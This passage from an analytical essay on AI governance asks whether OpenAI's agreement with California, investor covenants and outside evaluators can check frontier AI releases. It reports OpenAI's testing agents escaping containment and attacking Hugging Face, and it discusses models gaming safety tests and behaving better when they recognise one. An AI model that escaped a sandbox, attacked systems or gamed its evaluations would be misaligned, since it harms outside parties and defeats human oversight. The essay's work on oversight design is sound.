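| Reports and meetings | The company reports publicly each year, and its leaders meet officials regularly | 17, 18 | 15, 16 |
| Notice | The foundation gives 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes | 19 | 17 |

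The six decisions in paragraph 7 include changing the company's mission, selling the company, and creating new shares that carry votes on directors. These approval rights resemble the ones Microsoft once held, except that a charity holds them. They protect the foundation's control but don't let it stop a particular model.

Paragraph 8 affects safety more directly. Suppose finishing a safety test would delay a model by three months and cost shareholders $4 billion. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the $4 billion against the risk, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count it as a loss to shareholders. They could still argue that the money would serve the mission, for instance by paying for research, so the rule may restrict their reasoning more than their decisions.

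The rule covers only "safety and security issues", a phrase the memorandum doesn't fully define. Under the old structure, the mission came before profit in everything OpenAI did. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) gives lobbying as an example of a decision where the mission and profit might conflict but the new rule might not apply.

The safety committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI therefore can't avoid the committee's authority by relaxing those thresholds. The committee's approval right depends on a separate contract between the foundation and the company. California must receive a copy of the contract, but the public hasn't seen it.

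### Trigger, decider, remedy and waiver

The committee's power over releases and the state's power to enforce the memorandum give different answers to the four questions.

| | Committee's power over a release | California's power under the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The committee's own judgement about safety | OpenAI breaks a term |
| Decider | The committee | The San Francisco Superior Court (paragraph 24) |
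| Remedy | Safety measures, up to halting the release | None specified, so the court would choose |
| Waiver | The committee can approve the release | OpenAI and the state can end the memorandum together, in writing (paragraph 27) |

The memorandum does not oblige the committee to stop a model with any particular ability. If the committee approved a dangerous release after an honest review, California would find it hard to prove a breach. The state would have a better case if the company released a model against the committee's orders, or if the committee gave way for commercial reasons.

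OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general differ from a private contract mainly in who can waive the terms. OpenAI can't lawfully buy a waiver from an attorney general, as it could from Amazon by offering extra cloud business. California's memorandum also has no end date, whereas Amazon's commitment was due to expire in 2028. Because both states published their terms, journalists and campaigners can check whether OpenAI is keeping them.

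But public officials have their own interests. OpenAI agreed in paragraph 1 to keep its headquarters in California, and according to the memorandum, the company provides thousands of jobs and over $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. Officials who want to keep such an employer may hesitate to punish it. The public also can't easily force an attorney general to act. Musk applied for permission to sue OpenAI in California's name, and the attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk then lost the case he brought in his own name.

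The memorandum's text also has gaps. Only the foundation and the attorney general are parties, so California would probably have to sue the foundation for failing to make the company comply. The memorandum also calls OpenAI's commitments "representations", a word lawyers often use for statements of fact. OpenAI might argue that it kept some of them by setting up the promised structure, although the list begins with "It is therefore agreed". Unlike Amazon's letter, the memorandum contains no agreement that a breach would justify a court order.

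A right to notice is also much weaker than a right to consent. If the foundation planned to give up its sole right to appoint directors, California would have 21 days to study the plan and perhaps go to court. The 21 days don't start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, which makes it harder to rush a change through. But California would still need a legal reason to block the plan.

### The critics' objections

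Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The most obvious reason for doubt is that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board in October 2026, according to the critical review *OpenAI Report Card*. These nine would have to overrule or dismiss themselves. Paragraph 21 requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer provides part of it.

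Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets that board decide who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The memorandum gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but doesn't use that word about removing them. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Such a removal is unlikely for now, because if the foundation voted its 26% stake to keep a director, opponents would need about 90% of the remaining votes. Removal would become easier if new share sales reduced the foundation's stake.

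The foundation also has a financial reason to want rapid growth. It receives extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured, so a tenfold rise would value it at about $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could bias the safety committee towards releasing models.

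#### Who would check the models?

The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help them. Paragraph 13 entitles the foundation to reasonable free help from the company's employees, and the foundation decides how much it needs if the two disagree. But those employees might be reviewing their colleagues' work.

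Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is a reasonable description of who does the research, but not of who is responsible for safety under the memorandum, which gives the foundation's committee the final say on releases.

State officials would have even more trouble judging a model for themselves. Paragraph 20 lets California hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review the changes that require 21 days' notice, such as a sale of the company. That doesn't cover hiring engineers to test a model before release. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The memorandum doesn't require similar meetings with the safety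 committee.

In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its critics' petition contained "serious misconceptions" and that its nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. On its page about its structure, OpenAI argues that its mission and commercial success will "advance together". That may usually be true, but the safety committee is needed most when the two conflict.

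### What has happened since

The best evidence that the committee can hold back a release is testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter. He said in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a model to be delayed "two times", that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. This testimony partly answers Weissman's objection. No comparable evidence exists for the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

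However, Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long or why. The delays may also have happened before the memorandum existed. The committee's powers date from September 2024, and paragraph 9 preserves them "consistent with current practice". California and Delaware therefore protected a check that already existed.

The promise to appoint a second separate director had a clearer effect. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI. He joined the safety committee and may observe the company's board but not vote on it. The foundation said the attorneys general had helped strengthen its governance. *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum because it came about six weeks before the deadline, but the appointment did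 give the committee a member who can judge technical evidence himself.

#### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

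The power to halt releases was of little use here, because the models were still in testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded safer tests, but only if it knew about the problem. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. By itself, the attack is weak evidence of a breach, because employees may have misjudged the danger without any director weighing profit against safety. Records of what the directors knew and discussed would be much better evidence.

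#### A request to reopen the deal

In May 2026, before the attack, a coalition of California civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. EyesOnOpenAI (2026) argued that evidence from Musk's trial suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts during the state's review. If so, OpenAI may not have met the condition in paragraph 22, and California could argue that its promise not to object no longer holds. But undoing the restructuring would be very difficult because investors have since put billions of dollars into the new company. Bonta is not known to have reopened the agreement.

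### What California's lawsuit relies on

In late September 2026, California subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Bonta announced a lawsuit against the foundation and the company. The state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

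The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds. One is the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other is public nuisance law, which lets the state act against dangers to the public. The complaint doesn't name the memorandum as a legal ground or mention it in the introduction, though California could still use it as evidence of what OpenAI had promised.

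California accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, and of misleading the public about its precautions. The state blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, which is close to what paragraph 8 was meant to prevent. But to prove a breach of that paragraph, it would have to show what the directors had considered. The laws it chose let the state focus on what OpenAI did and told the public, and seek civil penalties, which the memorandum doesn't provide for. These are probably the main reasons California chose those laws, although Bonta hasn't explained the decision.

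The complaint also casts doubt on how much the state learned from its regular meetings with OpenAI. In paragraph 18, OpenAI agreed to provide timely information about its operations. California now alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI did admit to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

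Other states have acted against OpenAI without an agreement like California's. The Florida Attorney General sued under that state's consumer protection law, and 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI by June 2026, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, citing consumer and privacy laws (State attorneys general, 2026). Private groups can use some of these laws too. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

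A state can therefore sue over harm without a special agreement. OpenAI's agreements gave California and Delaware a say in who could stop a release before any harm occurred. The states had the bargaining power to demand this because a charity controlled OpenAI and wanted to restructure. Because Anthropic began as a company, its share listing gave no state the same opportunity.

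## What would a clause need in order to constrain a developer?

A clause could constrain a developer if the developer would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and if the companies that signed it couldn't simply agree to cancel it. None of the known investment or cloud clauses clearly meets both conditions. Research on ordinary business finance suggests how to write a clause that might meet both, but also why such a clause could achieve less than expected.

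### Who decides when a contract has gaps?

Nobody can write a contract today that lists every dangerous thing a model might do in 2029. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) explains that contracts have gaps partly because the parties can't describe future events precisely enough for a court to check which one happened.

A contract can still settle in advance who will decide. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) models an investor who cares only about money and an entrepreneur who also cares about other rewards, such as reputation. In an example from *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001), an entrepreneur owns 10% of a project and would lose $100 of personal benefits if it closed.

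- If closing the project would save $200, the two people together are better off closing it. The investor would close it. The entrepreneur would get only $20 of the saving, so would keep it going.
- If closing would save only $80, they are better off continuing. Now the entrepreneur would make the better choice and the investor the worse one.

The best contract therefore gives control to the investor in some circumstances and to the entrepreneur in others. (A later comment on *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* showed that the main result about such arrangements needs an additional condition.)

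The model includes only the payoffs to the two parties to the contract. If a developer and its investor would both gain from a launch that endangers other people, either would launch, so it makes no difference which of them has control. A safety clause has to give the decision to someone who takes the harm to others into account.

The signatories can also renegotiate. In Hart's first example, the investor could pay the entrepreneur anything from $80 to $180 to close the project, and both would gain. Companies can remove a safety clause through the same kind of bargain. Hart and Moore found that the freedom to cancel and rewrite a contract severely limits how the original can provide for later changes. According to *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992), a study of debt and competition, renegotiation can undermine a commitment when both sides have the same information, but generally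 not when one side knows more. Compute partners often know a lot about their developers, so the two sides should find it easier to agree on the price of a waiver.

### What lenders do after a breach

Loan covenants are the best-studied promises of this kind. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) examined breaches by US public companies from 1996 to 2008. Nearly 40% of the companies broke a financial covenant at some point. Lenders almost always waived the breach but usually got something in return.

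For example, Digital Generation Systems broke a limit on its debt in 2005. Its lenders excused the breach but cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved its permitted capital spending. Across the sample, the chance that a company forced out its chief executive rose from about 1.5% before a breach to roughly 4% in the quarter after it. Companies also spent less on acquisitions and equipment, and their cash flow and share prices tended to recover. Nini and colleagues still found an effect after trying to rule out that these companies would have changed course anyway.

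A waiver doesn't prove that a covenant was useless, because a partner could excuse one missed safety test on condition that the developer pay for better tests next time. But lenders use their bargaining power to get repaid. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* found that companies that breached covenants cut jobs and investment mainly at less productive sites and in non-core businesses. A lender to an AI developer might put safety research in the same category, since it earns little revenue.

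A breach also allows the lender to act but doesn't require it to. Chodorow-Reich and Falato (2017), in *The Loan Covenant Channel*, studied bank loans during the 2008–09 financial crisis, when about a third of loans breached a covenant each year. After a breach, the weakest banks were over 20 percentage points more likely than the strongest to reduce the loan, so the borrower's treatment depended partly on its bank's financial health. An investor might likewise enforce a safety covenant when it wanted its money back and ignore a worse breach when it didn't.

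#### Where to set the trigger

A strict covenant catches more companies in real trouble but also catches healthy ones. Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023), in *Losing Control?*, found that the share of US public companies reporting a breach fell by roughly 70% between 1997 and 2019, mainly because lenders accepted looser terms to avoid false alarms. The share of healthy borrowers that breached a covenant in a year fell from over 5% to under 0.5%, but the share of distressed borrowers that covenants caught also fell, from more than 70% to about half.

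That may have been a sensible trade-off for lenders. Griffin and colleagues found that over half of the breaches led to no important change in the loan, so many of the alarms wasted time. But lenders and borrowers bear most of the losses from a missed case themselves, whereas if an AI safety test misses a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on people outside the contract. A developer and an investor who choose the trigger together will therefore probably make it too loose.

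### Loans that reward sustainability

Sustainability-linked loans are a closer comparison because their interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets a nonfinancial target, such as lower emissions or fewer workplace injuries. The borrower can spend the money on anything.

*ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,831 of these loans, worth $989 billion, from 2016 to 2021. Borrowers tended to have good environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores before borrowing, and their scores did not improve afterwards. About 37% of the loans had no public information on what the target was or how it affected the interest rate. ESG performance worsened among borrowers with these less transparent loans, while the more transparent borrowers maintained theirs.

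The rewards and penalties were often tiny. The interest rate on one loan to the packaging company Crown Holdings changed by 0.025 percentage points for each step in the company's sustainability rating. On $1 billion of debt, that is $250,000 a year. Kim and colleagues contrast this with a loan to HP, whose rate would rise five times as much if HP's credit rating fell one step. If a safety delay cost a developer $1 billion, a penalty of $250,000 would be 4,000 times too small, even if the developer were certain to pay it.

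Other studies had mostly similar results. *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?* also found no significant improvement among borrowers. Du, Harford and Shin (2023), in *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?*, found that these borrowers defaulted less often, but mainly because banks had chosen safer companies. By contrast, *Green versus Sustainable Loans* reports that environmental and governance scores rose after sustainable loans. Companies that choose such loans may already have been improving, so this is weaker evidence that the loans caused the change.

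Standards may be rising. The FCA's *The sustainability-linked loans market* (2025), a letter to banks from Britain's financial regulator, describes more relevant targets and a few cases in which banks removed a loan's sustainability label. But it still calls the effect on interest rates negligible. In 2023, the FCA had warned that banks might accept weak targets because the loans counted towards their own sustainable finance quotas. An AI investor that wanted to advertise a "safety-linked" investment would have a similar reason to accept an easy test.

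The most useful finding for AI safety is that transparent borrowers kept up their standards. A covenant may therefore be better at preventing a careful developer's standards from slipping than at reforming a careless developer.

### The arithmetic of compliance

A developer that cares only about money will keep a promise if:

*chance of detection × chance of enforcement × penalty > gain from breaking it*

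Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by launching a model before an outside tester has finished. If the investor has a 50% chance of finding out, and a 20% chance of acting if it does, the developer has a 10% chance of paying the penalty, which must therefore exceed $10 billion to deter the launch. If the chance of detection is 90% and the chance of enforcement after detection is 95%, the developer has an 85.5% chance of paying, and a penalty of about $1.2 billion is enough. Making detection and enforcement more certain allows a much smaller penalty, which is also a more believable threat.

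#### Would the investor enforce it?

The investor has its own calculation. It will enforce the covenant only if enforcing costs it less than the harm it avoids. Suppose that:

- a delay would reduce the value of the developer by $4 billion
- an early launch has a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the developer's owners $100 billion (an expected loss of $1 billion) and everyone else $500 billion (an expected loss of $5 billion)
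- the accident would also damage each investor's other interests, such as its reputation or its shares in other companies, by an expected $300 million.

The delay is worthwhile for society, since it costs $4 billion and avoids $6 billion of expected harm. The table shows what different investors would do. The lender is owed $10 billion, which it would lose in an accident, and a delay adds half a percentage point to its risk of not being repaid.

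| Who holds the covenant | Cost of enforcing | Harm avoided | Enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with 1% of the shares | $40m | $10m + $300m | Yes |
| Investor with 27% | $1,080m | $270m + $300m | No |
| Investor with 27% that would also lose $500m of cloud profit | $1,580m | $270m + $300m | No |
| Lender with no shares | $50m | $100m + $300m | Yes |

With these numbers, any shareholder with more than 10% would let the launch go ahead. A larger stake makes the investor care more about the developer's profits, while its other interests stay the same. A large shareholder may therefore be the worst enforcer of a safety covenant, especially if it also sells the developer computing power.

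The result holds only if the delay would cost the owners more than the accident would. If the expected loss to the owners were $5 billion instead of $1 billion, every investor in the table would enforce, and the largest would have the most reason to. The table also omits a problem that Hart explains. Each small shareholder bears the full cost of supervising a company but shares the benefits with all the others, so each tends to leave the work to someone else.

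Lenders seem better suited to enforcing such a clause because they gain little from a successful early launch but can lose the whole loan in a disaster. A lender that also sells chips to the developer, or can convert its loan into shares, loses much of this advantage. No lender has a financial reason to prevent harm that wouldn't affect repayment.

### A specimen covenant

The table sets out a hypothetical covenant for an investor putting $8 billion into a developer. The money first goes into escrow, an account that a neutral agent controls.

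| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Payment | The investor pays $8 billion into escrow at signing and receives all its shares. The agent pays the developer $2 billion every six months. |
| Trigger | The developer lets anyone outside the company use a covered model without a certificate, even in a small trial. A covered model is one that took more than a stated amount of computing to train, or that beats the developer's last certified model on listed tests of ability. |
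| Decider | A named outside evaluator. It issues a certificate if it has tested the final version for at least 30 days and the model has passed every listed safety test. |
| Remedy | Within ten days of hearing from the evaluator that the developer has broken the covenant, the agent gives all the money left in escrow to an independent safety research fund. |
| Waiver | The companies can't change the covenant, excuse a breach or replace the evaluator without the written consent of a third signatory that has no financial interest in either company. |

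The payment dates don't depend on sales or launches, so the developer gets its money on time even if it holds a model back for a year. The trigger covers small trials because Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India was a small trial. The developer can't meet the requirement by certifying an old version, provided the evaluator can check which version customers are using.

An ordinary withheld tranche would be a much weaker remedy. If an investor refuses to pay $2 billion for new shares, the developer keeps the shares and can sell them to someone else, losing only $100 million if it has to accept 5% less. In the specimen, the investor already has its shares, so the developer loses the whole sum. The money goes to a research fund because the investor might otherwise hand it back as part of a new deal.

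The third signatory is meant to prevent such deals. It could be a charity or a public official, and signing the contract would let it go to court where an outsider could not. The developer and the investor could still make other agreements, but they couldn't take the money out of escrow without the third signatory's consent.

Courts might object to the remedy, because American judges often refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of a loss. Lawyers drafting the clause might therefore do better to make each instalment conditional on the developer having kept the covenant than to call the forfeited money a penalty.

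The covenant also gets weaker as the agent pays out the money. Using the 85.5% chance of paying from the earlier example:

| Instalments already paid | Money left in escrow | Largest gain from a breach that the covenant would deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8bn | $6.8bn |
| One | $6bn | $5.1bn |
| Two | $4bn | $3.4bn |
| Three | $2bn | $1.7bn |
| Four | Nothing | Nothing |

If a three-month delay would cost the developer $6 billion, the developer would wait before the first instalment is paid but not afterwards. The companies could keep more of the money in escrow for longer, although the developer would then have less use of it. They could also let the third signatory ask a court to stop an uncertified release, so that a rich developer couldn't pay to break its promise.

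#### Why would anyone sign?

A developer that already planned to do the tests would give up little by signing and would make its promise more believable, which seems to be how the more transparent sustainability-linked loans work. Specialists also support outside testing. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. In it, 98% agreed that developers should commission third-party audits of their models, although agreeing to that is much easier than risking $8 billion on the result.

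An investor that sells the developer's models to its own customers has some reason to want tests. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost when the model gives bad advice or offends someone. The supplier may spend less on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because it doesn't receive all the benefits. A covenant could make up part of that shortfall. But Tsoy considers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks, for which a reseller's own losses are a much poorer guide to the harm.

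### Could today's outside evaluators be the decider?

Venture capital contracts already tie some terms to decisions that neither the founder nor the investor makes. Hart describes a study of 213 investments in which founders could gain a larger share of the profits if, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved their product. The FDA has the legal power to keep an unapproved drug off the market, but an AI evaluator has only the powers that a contract or the developer gives it.

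The most promising candidates date from the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI also gave outside evaluators access that autumn.

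METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but Anthropic can remove confidential information. The first major test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

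These limits would matter less for the specimen covenant than for public debate. The escrow agent needs to know only whether the evaluator has issued a certificate, and that reveals no trade secrets. The public, however, would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, because it couldn't tell whether the evaluator had been careful or generous in issuing the certificate.

An evaluator can have some influence even without a covenant. In May 2026, after reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in line with their discussions.

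The critic SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator.

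A covenant could fix the problem of authority by requiring the third signatory's consent before Anthropic could remove METR. It could also have the escrow account pay for more staff, so that the evaluator wouldn't depend on the developer for money. It could do little about friendships between evaluators and Anthropic's employees. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator can meet both conditions and still find it hard to cost a friend's employer $8 billion.

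### How the covenant could fail

#### Gaming the test

A developer could train a model to do well on the tests listed in the contract without making it safer. The model might also behave better when it recognises a test, which Anthropic includes among the problems evaluators need to understand. Letting the evaluator change some of the tests without notice would make them harder to train for, but the developer could then complain that it had agreed to rules it couldn't see.

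A numerical limit gives a developer reason to word its claims carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement may have been right. But if $8 billion had depended on staying below two, no outsider should have relied on Anthropic's own estimate. METR also found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an honest evaluator might struggle to say whether a developer had crossed such a limit. The specimen avoids part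 of this problem by depending on whether a model has passed specific tests.

The covenant also does not cover harm before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, when no customer was using the model. A wider trigger could include training and internal use, but those are harder for an outsider to observe.

#### Finding another investor

A developer that dislikes the covenant can raise money from another investor. This is easy for a company as rich as Anthropic, whose stock market listing raised ten times the specimen's $8 billion. Hart notes that venture capitalists have less control in later funding rounds, when a company needs less money relative to its expected profits. The best time to ask for a safety covenant is therefore early, before anyone knows whether the developer will become important.

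#### Objections from competition authorities

Investors could close off this escape by all insisting on the same covenant. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with the developers they fund, and a regulator might see a joint demand for slower releases as an agreement to hold back rivals. Even one such investor could misuse a covenant that revealed a rival's launch dates or let the investor delay them. The specimen reduces this risk because the evaluator deals directly with the developer and the investor has no say in the certificate. A common standard from an independent body might raise fewer concerns than one the investors wrote together, though lawyers would still need to check it.

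#### Helping a less careful rival

A developer that waits for a certificate may lose customers and influence to a less careful competitor that launches immediately. The world could then be less safe even though the covenant worked as written. The windfall clause avoids this problem only on the assumption that every competitor signs. The specimen could let the third signatory suspend the covenant when a rival releases a similar model without testing it, but developers could then find grounds to request a suspension in almost any month.

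In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause training unilaterally. No investor's contract is known to have secured the promise, so Anthropic could drop it by changing its own policy. The specimen clause wouldn't have prevented this, because it covers releases and not training. A version that covered training would have put money at risk.

Anthropic might have agreed to such a covenant in 2023, when it needed investors more and had just published the promise. By 2026 it could have argued that pausing alone would only help its competitors, and it might have been right. Under the covenant, it would have had to persuade someone with no shares in the company of this before it could withdraw the promise without penalty.
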